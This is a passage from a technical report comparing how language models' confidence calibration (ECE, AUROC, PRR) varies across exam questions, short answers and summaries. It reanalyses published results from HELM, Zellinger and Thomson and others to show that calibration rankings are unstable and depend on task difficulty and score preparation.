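| TCE | Calibration, but only where it changes a decision | Probabilities for a fixed list of outcomes, a loss function and many labelled examples |
| AUROC | Ordering of right and wrong outputs | Any confidence score, and a pass mark for summaries |
| PRR | Ordering of individual outputs by quality | Any confidence score and any quality metric |
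| RCE | Whether average quality rises with confidence | Any confidence score, any quality metric and enough outputs to rank the groups reliably |
| Size of conformal prediction sets | How many options the model can't rule out | A fixed list of options with probabilities, and labelled examples from the same task |

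## What does a single table covering all three kinds of task show?

Few researchers have applied one calibration measure to multiple-choice questions, short answers and summaries and published the results side by side. The best-known attempt at a uniform benchmark left out summaries. A later paper on routing queries between models includes summaries, although its aim isn't to compare tasks.

### HELM and the missing summaries

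*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), or HELM, tested 30 models under the same conditions on 16 core datasets. The goal was to report seven properties for each dataset: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. The paper lists only 98 of the 112 combinations of dataset and property, although Bommasani, Liang and Lee write in the announcement, *Language Models are Changing AI*, that they measured all of them. The two summarisation datasets, CNN/DailyMail and XSum, have no figures for calibration, robustness or fairness.

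The paper gives two reasons for the 14 gaps. Most of the missing measurements are not well defined, such as the toxicity of a model's writing on a test where it writes nothing. For the rest, the researchers doubted that the measurement would be valid, as with altering long texts to test robustness or fairness. The explanation doesn't mention calibration, so either reason could apply to it. The first may apply to summarisation, because an appendix defines calibration only for classification tasks, in which the model divides its probability between a fixed set of labels, and summaries have no such set.

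Open-ended questions don't have one either, but HELM reports calibration for several sets of them, and the results vary widely. A model from Cohere had an ECE of 0.06 on questions about stories, while three models from AI21 Labs had ECEs of roughly 0.5 or more on the same set and several others. The AI21 figures are doubtful, because HELM states elsewhere that AI21's system returned incorrect probabilities, and gives this as a reason for *not* reporting those models' calibration.

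Leaving out summaries was probably wise. Bommasani and colleagues report that human raters judged the reference summaries in these datasets to be worse than the models' summaries. Correctness labels based on those references would have penalised good summaries and distorted any calibration figure calculated from them.

HELM is unlikely to fill the gap now. According to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, its leaderboards have accepted no new evaluations since June 2026.

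### One calibration measure on six tasks

In *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) report accuracy and ECE for nine models on six tasks. They wanted to find the best confidence thresholds for cascades. To predict a cascade's error rate, they needed confidence scores that worked as probabilities on every task.

Two of the tasks are multiple choice: MMLU and MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. TriviaQA and TruthfulQA have short written answers, GSM8K has mathematical word problems, and XSum asks for summaries of news articles. The procedure for each model and task was:

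1. **Get a raw confidence score.** On multiple-choice questions, this is the largest probability among the options. On the other tasks, it is a form of P(True): the probability of Y in reply to "Is the proposed answer true?"
2. **Grade the answer.** For open-ended questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet compares the answer with reference answers. For summaries, it ignores the reference and gives 1 to 5 points each for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. A summary counts as correct only if it gets 5 on all four.
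3. **Spread out the scores.** A formula stretches the scores near 0 and 1.
4. **Recalibrate.** A logistic regression, fitted on about 300 graded examples, turns the stretched score into a probability of being correct.
5. **Compute ECE.** This uses about 1,000 new examples (1,531 for MMLU and 517 for TruthfulQA), sorted into ten bins with equal numbers of answers.

The third step is necessary because instruction-tuned models give so many scores close to 1. For multiple-choice questions, a raw score $p$ becomes

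$$\xi = \log\frac{1}{1-p}.$$

Going from 0.98 to 0.99 then changes the score as much as going from 0.50 to 0.75, because both halve the remaining doubt. The recalibrated confidence is

$$\phi = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+b\xi)}},$$

where the regression chooses $a$ and $b$ to fit the graded examples.

(The paper has a second formula for written answers, with a separate branch for scores below 0.5. As printed, it gives 0.10 and 0.90 the same value, which would make a firm "no" look like a firm "yes". This is presumably a missing minus sign.)

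Here are the results for one task of each kind, in per cent:

| | MMLU: correct | MMLU: ECE | TriviaQA: correct | TriviaQA: ECE | XSum: correct | XSum: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 42.5 | 3.8 | 37.2 | 5.8 | 9.4 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.2 | 4.0 | 63.3 | 4.5 | 21.2 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.4 | 4.1 | 78.7 | 6.2 | 50.8 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81.5 | 2.4 | 92.8 | 2.3 | 84.5 | 6.0 |
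| Llama 3.1 405B | 85.2 | 2.9 | 94.9 | 3.0 | 83.9 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Coder | 75.3 | 5.3 | 70.2 | 8.9 | 69.3 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 82.0 | 4.9 | 87.6 | 3.2 | 95.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 74.9 | 4.7 | 90.0 | 2.8 | 97.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 83.6 | 4.8 | 96.2 | 2.1 | 99.0 | 0.7 |

In the table, calibration seems slightly better on summaries, with an average ECE of 3.5%, than on MMLU (4.1%) or TriviaQA (4.3%). The models' ranking also changes a great deal between tasks. Llama 3.1 70B has the lowest ECE on MMLU and the highest on XSum, while GPT-4o ranks seventh on MMLU and first on the other two.

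### Do the rankings really reverse?

Zellinger and Thomson don't compare the rankings, but their figures are enough to calculate *Spearman's rank correlation*. It is 1 if two tasks put the models in the same order, −1 if the order is exactly reversed, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s ranks on the two tasks and there are $n$ models,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

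For MMLU and XSum, the squared rank differences add up to 190, which gives $1 - 1140/720 = -0.58$. Llama 3.1 70B contributes 64 of the 190 because it moves from first place to ninth.

With nine models, a correlation has to be about 0.70 or more in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. None of the three pairs reaches that. The last column below uses a second set of ECEs from the same paper, which Zellinger and Thomson computed without stretching the scores first:

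| Correlation between ECE rankings | With stretched scores | Without |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU and XSum | −0.58 | −0.21 |
| MMLU and TriviaQA | 0.27 | −0.32 |
| TriviaQA and XSum | 0.20 | 0.47 |

The models, questions and grades are the same in both columns, yet one correlation changes sign and the apparent reversal between MMLU and XSum mostly disappears. Even on MMLU, the rankings with and without stretched scores correlate at only 0.62. The ranking depends too much on how the researcher prepares the scores to be a stable property of the models.

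MMLU and MedMCQA are both multiple-choice tests, use the same kind of confidence score and need no judge, so their rankings should agree if the type of task determines the ranking. Their correlation is −0.73, a stronger reversal than between MMLU and XSum, while MedMCQA and XSum have a correlation of +0.67. The −0.73 is just large enough to be significant on its own, but six tasks form 15 pairs, so one such result is unsurprising. Llama 3.1 70B ranks first on MMLU and last on XSum, but it also ranks eighth on MedMCQA, so summarisation is not needed to explain its fall.

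HELM found a similar contrast between two multiple-choice tests of common sense. More accurate models were better calibrated on OpenBookQA but worse calibrated on HellaSwag.

The published figures also contain some errors. Zellinger and Thomson report their main ECEs in two tables, which differ for six of the 54 combinations of model and task: three on TriviaQA, two on TruthfulQA and one on MedMCQA. The largest relative difference is for GPT-4o mini on TriviaQA, whose ECE is 2.8% in one table and 1.4% in the other. Using the second table's figures, TriviaQA's correlation with MMLU falls from 0.27 to 0.20, and its correlation with XSum rises from 0.20 to 0.27. The MMLU and XSum figures are the same in both tables, so their correlation of −0.58 is unaffected. The averages at the bottom of the second table don't match its rows. The average ECE listed for MMLU is 5.0%, but the nine models average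 4.1%.

### The ECE of a perfectly calibrated model

Some of the differences between models are no larger than chance would produce. Suppose a bin contains 100 answers with a confidence of 0.70, and each has a 70% chance of being correct. The number of correct answers will rarely be exactly 70, and might be 66 in one such bin and 75 in another. These errors would cancel in an ordinary average, but ECE uses the absolute size of each gap, so they add up.

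If the true accuracy in a bin of $n$ answers is $p$, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a normal distribution, the average distance from the mean is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, times the standard deviation. A perfectly calibrated bin therefore has an average gap of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With $p = 0.70$ and $n = 100$, this is 3.7 percentage points. If all ten bins are like this, a perfectly calibrated model has an expected ECE of 3.7%, and its ECE in a single test would typically be between 2.8% and 4.5%. Most of the ECEs on XSum are in or below this range.

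The expected gap depends on accuracy, because $p(1-p)$ is largest when $p$ is 0.5 and shrinks as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. With 100 answers per bin, the gap is 4.0 points at an accuracy of 50% and 2.4 points at 90%. Even if every model were perfectly calibrated, those with accuracy further from 50%, in either direction, would therefore get a lower ECE. This helps explain how Llama 3.2 1B, which wrote an acceptable summary only 9.4% of the time, got a lower ECE on XSum than Llama 3.1 405B.

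The normal approximation is poor at very high accuracy, so GPT-4o's result on XSum needs an exact calculation. Its summaries failed 1% of the time, so a bin of 100 should contain one failure on average. The probability that a bin contains no failures is $0.99^{100} = 0.366$. Since deviations above and below the average must balance, the number of failures differs from one by $2 \times 0.366 = 0.73$ on average. Chance alone would therefore give an ECE of about 0.7%, the same as GPT-4o's measured ECE.

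The next table makes the same comparison for five of the models, assuming that every bin has the model's overall accuracy. Accuracy usually varies between bins, which would make the chance figures a little lower. MMLU has about 153 answers per bin and XSum has 100.

| ECE, in per cent | MMLU: measured | MMLU: chance alone | XSum: measured | XSum: chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.8 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
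| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.4 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.9 | 2.3 | 5.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.9 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 4.8 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The two best results, Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU and GPT-4o on XSum, have the ECE we would expect from a perfectly calibrated model on a test of this size. But the two large Llama models have about twice the expected ECE on XSum, as do GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B on MMLU, and chance in the test set doesn't fully explain those results.

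Part of that excess may come from sampling error in the recalibration. If 84.5% of Llama 3.1 70B's summaries are acceptable in general, the share in a sample of 300 will typically be off by about two points. The fitted curve then makes the confidence too high or too low in nearly every bin. The recalibration presumably used the same 300 articles for both large Llama models, so an unusually easy or hard sample could have affected both. Their similar results are therefore weaker evidence than two independent tests would be.

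GPT-4o mini's ECE may not be comparable with the other models' ECEs even within the column, because many of its scores are tied. On TriviaQA, 76.2% of its raw scores showed complete certainty, compared with 0.9% for GPT-4o and almost none for the Llama models. Recalibration can't separate identical scores, so hundreds of answers share the same confidence. Unless the researchers divided these ties arbitrarily, they can't form ten equal bins, and fewer, larger bins have less sampling noise.

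### Fewer bins or a different estimate

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) showed in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that this dependence on accuracy can reverse a conclusion. They recalibrated a family of image classifiers and plotted each one's ECE against its error rate. The relationship was nearly linear, but whether more accurate models seemed better or worse calibrated depended on the number of bins.

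They also worked out the size of the bias for a squared gap in a bin with $n$ answers. If $A$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $C$ is the confidence, the bias is

$$\frac{1}{n}\bigl(\mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(C) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, C)\bigr).$$

The first term gives accurate models an advantage, as in the calculation above. The last term increases that advantage, because the more accurate classifiers' confidence also tended to track correctness more closely. Discrimination can therefore lower a measured ECE, even though ECE isn't meant to measure discrimination.

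Using fewer bins reduces the noise but can make the estimated error too low, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same wide bin cancel out. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that, with a limited sample, the estimate can be too high or too low overall, and that adding bins doesn't always help. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derived limits on the total bias and the number of bins that minimises them.

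Zellinger and Thomson recommend 10 or 20 equal-count bins and an ECE of at most 10%. That limit means little without a sample size. With 300 test answers in 20 bins, a perfectly calibrated model with 70% accuracy would have an expected ECE of 9.4% and would quite often exceed 10%.

Error bars don't fully solve the problem either. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) used the bootstrap, which recalculates the ECE on many random resamples of the same test answers. When the ECE was small, the resampled values were too high, and a few of the original estimates fell below their 95% intervals. This happens because resampling adds noise to the noise already in the test sample, and both raise the ECE.

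*V-ECE* (2026) instead fits the calibration curve on some answers and tests it on others, so noise in the fitted curve can't inflate the estimate. A badly fitted curve lowers the estimate, so the method can miss real miscalibration.

### Why the columns measure different things

Even without sampling noise, an ECE of 4% would not mean the same thing on MMLU and XSum. The raw confidence comes from the option letters on MMLU and from a question about the finished answer on XSum. The wording of that question also fits summaries badly. A model can assign high confidence to its summary being true, but the grading rule still counts the summary as "incorrect" if it loses a point for fluency.

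Claude gave full marks on all four qualities to 99% of GPT-4o's summaries and 95.2% of Qwen2.5 72B's, even though the grading rule sounds demanding. GPT-4o therefore had only about ten failures among 1,000 summaries, far too few to show whether its confidence was lower when it failed. As with the quality thresholds discussed earlier, a different pass mark would change the share of summaries counted as correct and the curves fitted to the results.

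The larger problem is that every figure describes confidence after recalibration. A model that gives every answer a raw confidence of 0.99 and is right 70% of the time has a raw ECE of 0.29. Recalibration changes every score to about 0.70, and the ECE drops to roughly what chance alone would produce. But the score is still the same for every answer, so it is as useless for finding mistakes as the constant in the first section. Zellinger and Thomson describe the raw token probabilities of instruction-tuned models as typically overconfident, but their tables don't include raw ECE. They also leave out AUROC, so they don't show which models' confidence is useful for finding errors.

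If a developer has about 300 graded examples of a task, recalibrated confidence will usually be accurate to within a few points, whether the task is answering exam questions, answering trivia questions or summarising news. Zellinger and Thomson also checked this by rejecting every answer whose recalibrated confidence was below a chosen level. Keeping only answers with at least 90% confidence, for example, should give an error rate below 10%. Error rates approximately met such targets across models and tasks.

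But each task had its own fitted curve, so the low ECEs don't show that a raw score of 0.9 means the same thing on MMLU and XSum. If it did, the researchers would have had little reason to fit separate curves. Testing this would require fitting one curve on exam questions and applying it to summaries, or comparing the curves.

### More recent comparisons

All nine models date from 2024, and the closest studies from 2026 each cover only some of the three kinds of task. Wang, Xiao and colleagues tested five newer commercial models, but only on open-ended questions. Jin and colleagues covered multiple-choice and open-ended questions, with a different measure for each, but not summaries. They also trained models on PopQA and tested them on TriviaQA, and vice versa, to see whether better calibration carried over to new questions in the same format. That separates the effect of the questions from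 the effect of the format.

*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison of formats. It tested models on questions about patient records, once with free-text answers and once with a list of options. Accuracy was similar in both formats, and the models ranked in largely the same order. The researchers used the multiple-choice version to measure calibration because it gave them probabilities they could assess directly.

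| Multiple-choice version | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.7% | 0.123 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.0% | 0.039 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Described as high | 0.045 |

Llama 3.1 70B was the most accurate model but had about three times the ECE of Llama 3.3 70B. It was right 95.7% of the time, and confidence can't exceed 100%, so overconfidence can account for at most 4.3 points of its 12.3-point ECE. At least 8 points must therefore come from underconfidence. The same limit on overconfidence applies to any task on which a model rarely fails, including XSum for GPT-4o.

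Liu and colleagues have calibration results for both summarisation and MMLU, but only the MMLU scores are the models' own confidence.

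## Does the choice of task change which model or method comes out best?

The choice of task can change how models rank by accuracy, how they rank by calibration, and how confidence scores rank by their ability to pick out poor answers. The reasons differ for each ranking.

### Accuracy with and without the options

Chandak and colleagues ranked 17 models on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, once with the answer options and once without them, using answer matching. They used only questions that people judged answerable without options. Three commercial chat models, GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, ranked higher without the options. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 27B and a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs fell considerably. On GPQA-Diamond, WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout fell the most. Removing the options lowered accuracy on GPQA-Diamond by over 20% across models, and the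 best model reached only 60%.

The grader probably didn't cause these changes, because switching between three matchers never changed the ranking significantly. The choice of questions had more influence. On the full MMLU-Pro, which includes questions that make little sense without their options, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B also dropped considerably, although they hadn't on the filtered set. Some of the changes were statistically significant, but small ones mean little, because a score of 60% on the 126 filtered GPQA-Diamond questions, for example, has a standard error of more than four percentage points.

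Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, found that six chatbots ranked in the same order by accuracy whether or not the questions came with answer options. The chatbots had web search and were asked about that day's BBC News stories in six languages. On one day in April 2026, they were asked the same questions with five options and with none, and three language models graded the free answers against a reference. Across 850 pairs of responses, accuracy was 86.9% with the options and between 70.2% and 71.1% without them, depending on the grader. The ranking was the same under all three graders.

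A simple model shows when the order can change. Let $k$ be the share of questions that a model can answer unaided, and $g$ the chance that it picks the right option on the rest. If it also gets the first group right with the options, its multiple-choice accuracy is

$$k + g(1-k).$$

If every model has the same $g$, removing the options doesn't change their ranking, and the weaker models lose the most. But suppose one model has $k = 0.60$ and $g = 0.20$, while another has $k = 0.55$ and $g = 0.40$. The first is better without options, but the second scores higher on the multiple-choice test, 73% to 68%.

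For the six news chatbots as a group, the figures imply a $g$ of about 0.55, far above the 0.20 expected from blind guessing. The answer options clearly helped a lot, but they seem to have helped all six about equally. Without the options, GPT-4o mini, the weakest, lost 22 points, Grok 4 lost 13 and Gemini 3 Pro lost 11.

In the tests by Chandak and colleagues, $g$ probably varied more. They noticed that models often solve a multiple-choice question as if it had no options, then try again if their answer isn't on the list. Models may differ in how well they do on the second attempt. The mix of models also differed. The marked falls were among models with downloadable weights, while Suzgun and colleagues tested only commercial chatbots.

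Two other features of the news study made the chatbots' ranking more likely to stay the same in both formats. The chatbots differed widely in accuracy, from 69.0% to 95.6% on multiple-choice questions in the main 14-day test. They also relied heavily on web search, and a chatbot that can't find the right article is at a disadvantage in either format. Over 70% of their errors in that test came from finding no relevant source or finding one with different details.

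The perfect agreement is still partly luck. The top three chatbots in the main test were within two points of each other, and the comparison of formats used at most 150 questions per chatbot. Gemini 3 Pro answered only 100 of them, in four of the six languages, so its rank is based on a different set of questions. All three graders agreed on 94.7% of the responses, so they don't provide three independent confirmations.

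Neither study measured confidence, but if the chatbots' average confidence had been 87% in both formats, it would have roughly matched their accuracy with the options and exceeded it by about 16 points without them.

### The hard-easy effect

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the *hard-easy effect*. Michael and colleagues found the same pattern in language models, in the study where average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%. They preregistered the study, committing to their main analyses in advance.

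They favour a simple explanation, which is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and so changes less than accuracy does when questions get harder. As a rough sketch, suppose that average confidence $C$ depends on accuracy $A$ along a straight line:

$$C = a + bA, \qquad 0 \le b < 1.$$

The overconfidence is then $C - A = a - (1-b)A$, which is zero at only one level of accuracy. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.375$, that level is 80%. Two invented models that follow this same rule can swap places:

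| | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions, strong model | 0.95 | 0.86 | −0.09 |
| Easy questions, weak model | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Hard questions, strong model | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Hard questions, weak model | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

The weak model looks better calibrated on the easy questions and much worse on the hard ones. Neither model is better at judging itself.

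Something very similar happened with real models. The table gives accuracy, average stated confidence and ECE for three of the 11 models. BoolQ has true-or-false questions, SciQ has science questions, and the other two sets come from the SAT and the law school admission test (LSAT).

| Accuracy / confidence / ECE | BoolQ | SciQ | SAT reading | LSAT logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 86% / 83% / 0.04 | 98% / 83% / 0.15 | 98% / 76% / 0.22 | 97% / 82% / 0.15 |
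| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% / 99% / 0.15 | 98% / 95% / 0.03 | 99% / 93% / 0.07 | 97% / 98% / 0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% / 86% / 0.17 | 91% / 95% / 0.05 | 84% / 86% / 0.12 | 34% / 89% / 0.57 |

OpenAI's o3 had the lowest ECE of all 11 models on BoolQ and the highest on SciQ, with an average confidence of 83% on both. Its ECE was low on BoolQ because its accuracy there happened to be close to 83%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more confident, which raised its ECE on BoolQ but gave it the lowest ECE on SciQ.

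The LSAT questions were hard for only some of the models. Four models answered more than 95% of them correctly, while the other seven got less than 46%. On the same questions, o3 was therefore underconfident by 15 points and Llama 3.1 8B overconfident by 55. (Only 86 of the original 230 questions remained, because Michael and colleagues kept only those for which every model gave a usable response.)

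Rank correlations calculated from the published ECEs of all 11 models are 0.96 between SciQ and SAT reading, the two easy sets, and −0.54 between BoolQ and SciQ. The negative correlation isn't quite significant with 11 models. When a model is almost always right, its ECE is mostly the amount by which its confidence falls short of 100%, so the most confident models come first on both easy sets. The 0.96 correlation therefore reflects the models' confidence more than their calibration.

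All four sets offer a fixed list of answers, so a calibration ranking can change completely even when no task involves free text or summaries. The unstable correlation between MMLU and XSum in Zellinger and Thomson's data is therefore less surprising.

### Changing the difficulty and nothing else

These question sets differ in subject as well as difficulty. Michael and colleagues therefore built LifeEval, which gives the model a person's sex and age. The model predicts their age at death and states how likely the prediction is to be correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true probability, so the difficulty can vary while the task stays the same.

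| Margin | Average confidence | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

The true probability rises by 82 points, but confidence rises by only 46. This is good evidence for the hard-easy effect because the wording of the questions hardly changes.

Models differed greatly in how much their confidence changed with the margin. Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence grows with difficulty, on a scale where 0 means that confidence fully adjusts to difficulty and 1 means that it doesn't change. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, so its confidence was practically the same for margins of one year and 20 years. The average was 0.73 for the six chat models and 0.17 for the five models marketed as reasoning models.

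Some of the reasoning models may have memorised the life tables. A language model checked the responses and found clear use of specific table values in about 71% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in almost none from Claude Sonnet 3.7. Claude Sonnet 3.7 still scored 0.18, so memorisation can't be the whole explanation.

Besides difficulty, who wrote the answers can also affect how models rank. On HaluEval, the models all rated answers that somebody else had written, though the prompt presented each answer as the model's own. About half the answers were deliberately false, so every model had the same "accuracy" of 52%. Their ECEs still ranged from 0.02 for o3 to 0.45 for Claude Sonnet 4, whose average confidence was 96%. Claude Sonnet 4 had tied for second on BoolQ, so its good calibration on its own answers didn't carry over to answers it hadn't written.

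### One family of models on two tasks

Rai, Kothari and colleagues (2025), in *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent*, compared three sizes of Llama 2, an older family of open models. They fine-tuned each size on two classification tasks. In the inference task, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the paraphrase task, it decides whether two questions mean the same. Confidence was the probability of the most likely class:

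| | Inference: accuracy | Inference: confidence | Inference: ECE | Paraphrase: accuracy | Paraphrase: confidence | Paraphrase: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 85.5% | 84.9% | 0.013 | 89.0% | 90.4% | 0.014 |
| 13B | 88.3% | 83.2% | 0.055 | 89.1% | 90.7% | 0.017 |
| 70B | 91.1% | 80.2% | 0.110 | 92.3% | 92.1% | 0.005 |

The smallest model has the lowest ECE on inference and the largest has the lowest on paraphrase, though the differences on paraphrase are small. Rai and colleagues describe all three models as underconfident on inference and overconfident on paraphrase. That fits the two smaller models, but the 70B model's average confidence on paraphrase was slightly below its accuracy.

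On inference, the more accurate the model, the less confident it was. The hard-easy effect doesn't predict this, because in the sketch above, confidence rises with accuracy, but too slowly. Fine-tuning may have affected the three sizes differently, and the study can't separate that effect from the effect of size.

The 70B model had the best Brier score on both tasks. On inference, it scored 0.170, against 0.220 for the 7B model. The 70B model was more accurate, which improves its Brier score. A developer choosing a model for inference would therefore pick the 7B model based on ECE alone, but the 70B model based on the Brier score alone.

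Using stated confidence would also reverse which model comes out best on inference. When Rai and colleagues asked the models for a percentage, the 7B model's stated confidence averaged 99% on both tasks, which made it overconfident by 13.5 points on inference. The 70B model's averaged 89.8%, only 1.3 points below its accuracy. Because the ranking can change with the confidence measure on the same task, using class probabilities on one task and stated percentages on another could produce a change in ranking that the tasks didn't cause.

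### Does confidence reflect the model or the question?

A model's confidence could vary from question to question because the model has some sense of its own abilities, or because some questions look hard to every model. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tried to separate these explanations using 20 models and six benchmarks covering general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. Before each model attempted a question, they asked it to say yes or no to whether it could answer. On five of the benchmarks, when a model answered correctly with extra information, they also asked whether it could have done so without that information.

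If all models placed the questions on the same scale of difficulty and differed only in the point at which they stopped answering yes, then when two models disagreed, the yes would nearly always come from the one that answers yes more often. The answers on the knowledge and legal benchmarks came fairly close to this pattern. Those on the reasoning benchmarks were more complicated, and the statistical model used in the analysis didn't fit them well.

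Moran and Whiting then looked at cases where models disagreed. If confidence reflects individual ability, a model that says yes should do better on that question than one that says no. They measured this relationship with *Kendall's τ*, a correlation that is 0 when the difference in confidence is unrelated to the difference in performance and 1 when the two always go together. The average over all pairs was 0.037 on SQuAD, a set of factual questions that they used without the accompanying passages, and 0.025 on OmniMath. These small correlations disappeared when they compared only models of similar accuracy.

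MathBench, a mathematics benchmark, was an apparent exception. Its average of 0.072 persisted among models of similar accuracy, but came almost entirely from pairs of one reasoning model and one non-reasoning model. The reasoning models were often solving the problem while deciding whether they could solve it. This still produces useful confidence, but the model has to work through the problem first.

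As a further test, Moran and Whiting asked a typical model for each benchmark the same yes-or-no question 20 times and used the share of yeses to predict whether it would be right. They compared this with the average answer of all the models:

| AUROC for predicting the model's success | Its own confidence | All models' average |
|---|---|---|
| LegalBench, Gemini Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 |
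| MathBench, GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| OmniMath, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| SciCode, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| SQuAD, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| SQuAD, GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The average matched or beat the model's own confidence every time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because averaging across many models removes much of the noise. A model's confidence could contain some information about its abilities that other models' confidence lacks, and still predict less well than the average. The paper's title is also broader than its tests, which used only yes-or-no answers and set aside any confidence a model gains by solving the problem first. In *Beyond Calibration*, confidence gained that way was the more informative kind in mathematics.

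The results help explain why calibration rankings are so unstable. Models that said yes more often than others on one benchmark tended to do so on the rest, with a typical correlation of about 0.5. If a model's tendency to say yes is partly fixed and its accuracy depends on the task, a model that says yes often will look well calibrated on tasks where it is usually right and badly calibrated on others. The best-calibrated model on an exam would then be the one whose tendency to say yes happens to suit the exam's difficulty.

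Moran and Whiting use "calibration" for what this report calls discrimination, so they didn't measure ECE. Their results are more relevant to systems that send each question to whichever model is most confident. In their tests, such a system would have gained very little over always using the more accurate model.

### Which confidence score works best on which task

The third ranking compares confidence scores on the outputs of a single model. Vashurin and colleagues tested almost thirty such scores on exam questions, short answers, mathematics problems, translations and summaries. They ranked the scores by PRR, which measures how well a score orders outputs by quality. The main tests used base versions of Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B.

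| Task | What did best | How sequence probability did |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (answer letters) | Scores from token probabilities | First for one model, second for the other |
| CoQA and TriviaQA (short answers) | Mostly agreement among samples | Strong, especially on CoQA |
| GSM8K (mathematics problems) | No single type of score | Well behind the best |
| Translation into English | Depended on the quality metric | Good under one metric for Mistral |
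| XSum (one-sentence summaries) | Agreement among samples | Close to random |

Sampling fell far behind on MMLU because the whole output is a letter. The probability of that letter already gives the share of samples that would contain it, so drawing ten samples only estimates the same number less precisely. Sampling did better than token confidence in the MMLU-Pro test by Tao and colleagues, but their model wrote an explanation first and they averaged token confidence over all of it.

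Stated confidence showed the opposite pattern in separate tests with instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o mini. It did best on MMLU but clearly trailed sampling on CoQA and TriviaQA. A developer who chose a confidence score using exam questions would therefore probably pick the wrong one for short answers. Huang, Liu and colleagues found a similar reversal for calibration. Consistency was better calibrated than self-evaluation on questions but much worse on summaries.

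Vashurin and colleagues also grouped the outputs of the two base models by length. *Average similarity* in the table is a sampling score. A small language model estimates how strongly each sampled response implies each of the others, and the score is the average over all pairs.

| PRR by output length | Sequence probability | Semantic entropy | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 characters | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
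| 3–6 characters | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 7–24 characters | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| 25–85 characters | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 86–138 characters | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 139–210 characters | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Over 210 characters | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

Sequence probability is the best of the three methods for outputs of up to six characters, and average similarity is the best for longer ones. The PRR of sequence probability falls from 0.71 for the shortest outputs to 0.26 for the longest, while that of average similarity is almost the same for both.

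It is hard to tell whether length makes sequence probability fail, because length and task are hard to separate here. Outputs of one or two characters are mostly letters from MMLU, and the longest ones come from mathematics, translation and summaries. The length groups also seem to pool outputs from different tasks, which can inflate PRR. If translations tend to get higher quality scores than summaries, a confidence score that is merely higher for translations will appear to recognise good outputs. A fairer test would compare short and long answers to the same questions.

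### Do newer methods close the gap on summaries?

Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, combined token probability with agreement among samples. For an output $y$ and $M$ other sampled outputs $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(M)}$, the simplest version of their uncertainty score is

$$\bigl(-\log p(y \mid x)\bigr) \times \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl(1 - s(y, y^{(i)})\bigr),$$

where $s$ is the similarity between two outputs, from 0 to 1. The first factor is large when the output is improbable, and the second when it differs from the other samples. Unlike average similarity, the formula compares only the output that the user sees with the rest, so disagreements among the other samples don't affect it.

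They tested three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on the same seven datasets. When the model always wrote the most likely next token, the average PRRs for the three models were:

| | Question answering | Translation | XSum summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| Average similarity | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Sequence probability | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
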